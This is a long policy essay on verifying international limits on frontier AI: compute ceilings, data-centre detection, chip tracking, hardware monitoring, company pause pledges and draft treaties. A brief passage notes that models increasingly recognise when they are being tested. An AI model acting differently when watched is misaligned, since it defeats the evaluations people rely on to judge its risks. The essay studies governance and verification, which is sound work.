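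Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations, the top of that thousandfold range, would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a standard unit. That many would fill at least 4,000 square metres and use as much electricity as 26,000 American homes. At the same rate, 20 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the bottom of the range, in two years, and they would fit in a few servers in a back room.

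The number of operations used to train a model is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling permits stronger models every year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving even under a ceiling below what companies commonly use now. The European Union already imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

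A limit on dangerous abilities would address people's fears more directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Such tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or further training may reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The rule would also take effect late, since a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it.

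Automated AI research is the hardest of the three to define. Companies already use AI for much of their engineering, and no obvious line separates a model that fixes a bug in training software from one that designs its own successor. Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of research but leaves open which kinds the ban should cover.

### What a rival can see from outside

Each government could start by using its own satellites to look for large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a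 shipping container. Detection is harder if a government disguises its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips could be hidden, though they think hiding the larger one would be difficult.

Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find later. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, though about a million might remain unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for 50 of Parshall's largest runs at once. A complete count would also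 need Beijing's help, because China makes some AI chips at home.

Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites, but only to someone who can read the meters. A site with 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American households, day and night. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at sites that used about that much power. The utility compared the power flowing into each area with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

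Parshall also estimates how many inspections it would take to find chips hidden inside larger American businesses. If a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 130 small sites, and about 235,000 business sites are large enough to hide one, a random visit has a one in 1,800 chance of finding chips. After about 5,400 visits, the chance of finding at least one site reaches 95 per cent. Spread over two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by the US workplace safety agency. A run one-tenth as large would use fewer sites, so finding one would take at least 21,000 visits a year.

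These estimates assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site and that they trust the data from the grid. The second assumption is reasonable for a government policing its own companies, but American officials would have little reason to trust Chinese meter readings they could not check.

### What stays hidden

Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what the computers were doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of a rival's computing by their own means, and that even spying and hacking would probably not give them steady access.

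Distributed training is another gap in verification. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could exceed some proposed ceilings by training across many small sites, though at a higher cost. He recommends combining chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections to counter this.

Developing new algorithms takes far less equipment than training a frontier model. Scher cites a study that found researchers had used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher considers such small amounts of computing effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice.

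A limit on training also doesn't prevent the theft of trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model without having to train it. Scher doubts that AI companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state. Hatz reports that some researchers see no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of weights. Hatz also reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

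### Methods that need the rival's cooperation

Learning more would require each government to admit the other's inspectors or instruments. Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods that do not depend on one another. If three methods each have a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, at least one will catch it about 94 per cent of the time.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
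|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and inspections | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Possible now, with access |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | New, and needs chips that resist tampering |
| Records that inspectors can re-check | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | A few years, and a data centre both sides trust |
| Devices attached outside the chips | Whether chips are training, or what data they exchange | From several months to two years for early versions |
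| Monitoring built into new chips | How many operations a chip performs | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Possible now, with uncertain results |

The simplest way to keep an inventory of chips is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections as relatively established, but locating chips by signal delay as novel. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This check requires no visit, but a state that extracted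 the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

Checking records of computation would resemble an audit. The owner would log every job, and inspectors would choose some to rerun in a data centre that both governments trust. If 5 per cent of the entries were false and a rerun always exposed them, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also compare the log with the site's capacity. If a site's chips could have worked for a million hours and only 700,000 were logged, the other 300,000 might have been used for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the shared data centre "a tall order". Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

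Devices outside the chips could measure power use or copy the data that chips exchange. In most large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and sharing results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) found that a simple meter on the building's power supply could usually detect this rhythm, and that hiding it was costly. They have not tested the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms.

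Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some external devices within several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one type before it is installed on existing chips. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for equipment that has to resist a rival state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both external devices and chip-based monitoring until research advances substantially.

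Monitoring built into new chips would take longest. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the methods a treaty would most need are the least mature. If work on counting a chip's operations began at the end of 2026, the estimates Ansari cites imply that enough of the new chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Older chips would still need another kind of monitoring.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on. But the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years despite employing tens of thousands of people in it. A secret AI project might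 need far fewer people, especially if AI did most of the research.

A legal right to inspect is also of limited use if governments are reluctant to exercise it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right.

### What an inspector might carry away

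Besides its models, an AI data centre may hold military plans, customers' private data and a company's most valuable research. Unlike a missile inspector, an inspector who could copy a model's weights could leave with the model itself. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore unusually severe for AI, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology would predict.

Some researchers want to replace human inspectors with software that both governments have read line by line. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such code can retain only the information the check requires, whereas nobody can guarantee what a person will remember.

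In the most ambitious version, a data centre's hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment* for each piece of code and data as it runs, a short string that can later be used to check the contents but doesn't reveal them. The owner later sends the original files to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. Software there confirms that the files match the strings, tests whether the work broke any rules and releases only the result. The tests also stay secret, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information, and an owner who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass.

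Parts of this already work. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organisations can run agreed code on one another's private data without exposing the data. They used *confidential computing*, a security feature of some recent AI chips. Harack thinks the feature is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that it might be "foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

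Each government would also have to trust the other's hardware. China has reason to suspect chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States has reason to suspect Huawei's. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so they consider external devices more promising. These can be simple enough for both countries to make together in older factories, and they resemble the factory sensor devised for the INF Treaty.

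Military computing remains the hardest case to check. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. But if a treaty exempted military sites altogether, a government that wanted to cheat could do so there. Harack and colleagues expect only limited checks on AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

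### How quickly a state could break out

Large radars such as the one near Krasnoyarsk took years to build, but AI companies build data centres much faster. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows 12 months. A centre that size would draw a hundred times as much power as the smallest that satellites reliably detect.

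Finke suggests that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, compared with six under the ABM Treaty, so that members can stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building. Four months would be a long time between the United States and China, because Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Even a short violation could therefore change either side's position.

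A state might not need to build anything to break a limit. At the rate Parshall uses, 100,000 H100s that had been lawfully used to answer customers' questions could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Engineers would need time to prepare the data and software, but satellites would detect no construction, so any warning would have to come from people or instruments inside the building.

Negotiators could slow such a breakout by having inspectors keep some chips switched off, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest for chips whose use nobody can verify. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can enter or leave each group of chips. The connection could then carry text answers but not the much larger updates that groups exchange when they train a model together. The owner would have to alter the equipment to break out, and inspectors might notice.

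A government that caught its rival training a forbidden model could also move quickly, turning its own data centres to the same work within weeks if it had kept enough chips and skilled staff. The violator would then gain little unless the violation stayed secret for months or the first few weeks were decisive. In Coe and Vaynman's model, faster cheating requires much better detection, so the case for trusting a limit depends heavily on how much a short lead in AI matters.

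### Closer to missile defence or to germ weapons?

The ABM Treaty limited large radars because they were harder to hide than interceptors, and an AI agreement could focus on large data centres for the same reason. But observers could infer a good deal about a radar's use from its location and direction, far more than they can about a data centre's use from its exterior. A limit on large training runs would therefore require inside access, which the ABM Treaty did not.

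Limits on algorithms and small experiments would be hard to check, as they are for biological weapons. Both kinds of research need only modest equipment and depend mainly on skilled work, and permitted research can look much like forbidden research. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar division, rating software as hard to observe and large-scale computing as partly observable. It also treats civilian and military AI as inseparable, which makes AI a harder case than nuclear technology.

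Some researchers are more hopeful. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with preparation, checking AI could become no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators have managed before. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly when leaders wanted an agreement. Harack and colleagues are also optimistic, even though they assume that training across many sites will work well and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

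Others think AI lacks the kind of measurement that made nuclear inspections work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

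The two sides are partly discussing different limits. Baker focuses mainly on AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, while Fujimoto and Benz focus on how a system will behave. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is strong against a limit on dangerous abilities but much weaker against a cap on training.

Even a limit on training compute becomes harder to check as it is lowered, and it will have to keep falling to stay useful as algorithms improve. At 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would mostly be looking for factory-sized sites, but at 10²⁴ they would have to find a few servers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to fail at finding hidden sites before they fail at tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. Most of the stronger verification methods also depend on only a few companies making advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may last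 only about as long as it would take to research and install those methods.

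## Restraint on frontier AI that has been proposed or tried

So far, companies have done more than governments to restrain frontier AI, mostly through promises they were free to change. Researchers have drafted far stronger measures, including a complete treaty, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has pursued one.

### Promising not to use a lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could keep a rival from attacking it out of fear of American AI. Under the proposal, the United States could still build the most powerful AI it can, but would commit not to use it to threaten another country's survival. It would be giving up only one use of a technology, whereas Nixon gave up a weapon in 1969.

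Such a promise does not have to convince the rival completely. Suppose a rival values the loss of its independence at −100 and a preventive war at −20. It will then prefer war if it thinks its chance of losing independence is above 20 per cent. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would abuse that advantage, the combined chance is 30 per cent and the rival attacks. If American promises lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits.

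Making even a partly believable promise is hard. An aggressive government would keep its word only if it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination, and a damaged reputation might hardly matter to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Sacrifices made in advance to show good faith do not help much either, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to make them, so that others leave it alone until it is ready. Intentions can also change with the next president.

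Patell and Guest suggest several measures that Washington could start on now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes. A more drastic idea is to house many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

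The 1969 decision to give up biological weapons did not make the United States less safe, even though many Soviet scientists thought it was a hoax. A promise to restrain AI would reduce the risk of war only if the rival believed it, so the same suspicion would defeat its purpose.

### Company pledges to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once its models reached certain abilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

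Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) blamed three problems:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished only after stronger models had come out.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground in Washington.
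- Some of the safeguards needed for stronger models were beyond any single company. RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to report publicly on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also said it would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained. It would do the same if all its close competitors could make that case and it could not match them. Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause would be hardest to make and might matter most.

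According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further. In November the center signed a statement, reproduced in its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI the company warns about.

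Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge was therefore always conditional, though Anthropic let people believe otherwise. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund prefer an honest retreat to a promise that nobody would keep, but they accept that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

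The pledge proved weaker than Nixon's decision for three reasons. The company had promised to stop work on its main product, whereas Nixon gave up weapons of little value. Anthropic's promise also depended on a future threshold that its tests could not identify, while the army could destroy a known stock of germs. Finally, a careless AI company could take Anthropic's customers and still cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent, whereas a Soviet germ arsenal did little to weaken American deterrence.

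Anthropic's policy was also easier to reverse than the decision to give up biological weapons. A president who wanted those weapons back would have had to reopen factories and, after 1975, break a treaty. Anthropic's board can amend the policy itself, and Anthropic lists three further versions of it between February and the end of May.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. The company kept this relatively inexpensive part of its promise but gave up the part that might have become very expensive.

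By June 2026, Anthropic had suggested a global pause on building the most powerful AI systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. Quartz (2026) quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's leaders, comparing AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, but notes that Anthropic did not call for an immediate pause of its own.

The forum essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* advocates a unilateral three-month pause that outsiders could verify. It argues that Anthropic had already changed the political debate by holding back a model with strong hacking abilities. That example suggests that restraint can draw attention, but it does not show that competitors would stop too.

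### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban before deployment comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out 15 draft articles. Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

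Because nobody knows exactly where that point lies, the draft forbids much of the work leading up to it:

- Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Within 120 days, members would bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities.
- They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
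- A council made up at first of only the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each would have a veto.

The research rule exists because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today.

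Many of the provisions have precedents in earlier treaties.

| Provision in the draft | Precedent |
|---|---|
| No interference with national technical means | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
| A numerical ceiling | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| Monitoring of factories | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Declaring where equipment is | START I, 1991 |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Chemical Weapons Convention |
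| A year's notice of withdrawal | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |

The proposal is only partly a ban before deployment. Nobody has built superintelligence, but between 50 and 100 models had passed the training ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but companies would have to stop making successors of the same size. The 1967 ban on orbital weapons imposed no comparable requirement.

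The inspection rule also has a serious weakness, because inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of the whole council. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. The complaints procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar flaw. Each country would still have its own intelligence, and monitors would already be inside the declared data centres, but a veto would do the most harm by blocking inspections of secret sites.

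The treaty's enforcement terms go well beyond anything the Cold War rivals accepted. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that left the treaty would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The logic is consistent if a single violation could kill everyone. But the treaty would require two nuclear powers to agree in advance to limited attacks on their own territory, which they would probably do only if both were already convinced of the danger.

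Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their case depends on both countries joining.

### A ceiling with an end date

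Other proposals focus on the computing ceiling itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a register of chip owners, and controls on chip production and export. An expert panel would revise the ceiling regularly and could lower it whenever a new model matched the previous best with less computing.

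A ceiling also needs a rule for when to raise or remove it. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight comparable agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early. He considers the ABM Treaty similar to a cap on AI because it limited both existing and future technology and required its parties to forgo a possible military advantage.

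Finke's own plan would cap training for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap, including protection against rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The plan draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and left binding limits for later. Finke would impose limits from the start because AI changes much faster.

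He also considers simpler rules for ending the cap. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race. The cap could instead end after a period without AI accidents, but such a period would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could decide, but governments might refuse to be bound by it if its view of the risks differed from their own.

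The table compares exit terms for three real treaties and the two AI proposals. All five let a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events".

| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| New START | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months, with the removal or disabling of large groups of chips |
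| Finke's proposal | 5 years, extendable by 2 | 4 months |

The two AI proposals differ because they guard against different dangers. Scher and colleagues want time to ensure that a departing member cannot build superintelligence. Finke is more concerned about countries outside the agreement. If none of them could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, because the American exit from the ABM Treaty and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty were so contentious. Leaving it out would probably reduce support for the agreement, since Pentagon officials insisted on such a clause in 1972.

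Finke's plan also lets members escape the cap by letting it expire. If they cannot agree on new conditions after five years, the cap ends unless they agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume the race could therefore reject every proposed condition and let the cap expire, without having to claim that anything extraordinary had happened. The five-year limit makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also gives companies and armed forces a date to prepare for.

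### Stopping one dangerous kind of work

A narrower pledge could leave existing models alone and stop one kind of experiment, as the American moratorium on anti-satellite tests does. Biologists accepted similar limits at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where they agreed to voluntary guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially risky experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, while other work continued.

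The most obvious candidate for restraint in AI is research that AI systems carry out without human oversight. Miles Brundage has suggested forbidding it when the risks are high. Finke mentions limits on systems that can copy themselves or mount cyberattacks without human help, but notes that nobody has a definition of these abilities that would hold up against deliberate evasion. A rule about human oversight avoids part of that problem because it concerns what developers do, not what a model might be able to do. However, removing people from a research process leaves no trace outside the building, unlike destroying a satellite, which leaves debris that other countries can track.

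The nearest thing to a test moratorium in practice came from a company. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone can check such a pause, because general releases are public. But it does not in itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them in its own research, the activities that would worry a rival government most.

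### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only on principles and channels for talking. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and neither could check the other's command systems. The 1963 UN resolution on orbital weapons was also non-binding and required little sacrifice, but it named an act that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid, and a treaty followed within four years.

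The summits of 2026 added the channel for AI incidents and, according to the American account, an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Neither step limits the models that companies may train. The channel could still help each government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

Wider efforts have gone ahead without the two leading powers. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

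Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He made this call before Washington and Beijing had settled the main points between themselves, whereas the General Assembly acted in 1963 after Washington and Moscow had done so.

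### Cost, checking and support

The forms of restraint differ in what a country would give up by going first and how closely rivals would have to monitor each other. The last column gives the status of each at the start of December 2026.

| Form | Cost to the first mover | Need for checking | Support in Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to abuse a lead | Low for a statement, very high for chips held abroad | High, because the promise works only if the rival believes it | No sign that either government is considering the stronger measures |
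| Ban on superintelligence | High for a country that stops alone, lower if both stop together | Very high, including checks on research | Neither backs a treaty, though both favour human control in some form |
| Cap on training | High alone, and higher for the leader even in a joint cap | High, with access to data centres | Trump opposes new guardrails, and China criticised calls for a slowdown |
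| Moratorium on one kind of work | Moderate, because other development continues | High for work inside a laboratory, low for public releases | No joint pledge, but the closest to what both leaders already say |

A moratorium on AI research without human oversight would therefore be the easiest of these to propose. It would apply to AI research a principle that both governments have accepted for nuclear weapons, and it would let them keep competing with the models they have. Either government could pledge to observe it if the other did the same, as Fermi and Rabi suggested for the hydrogen bomb. But their proposal relied on detecting tests from a distance, and verifying an AI pledge would require people or instruments inside the rival's laboratories.
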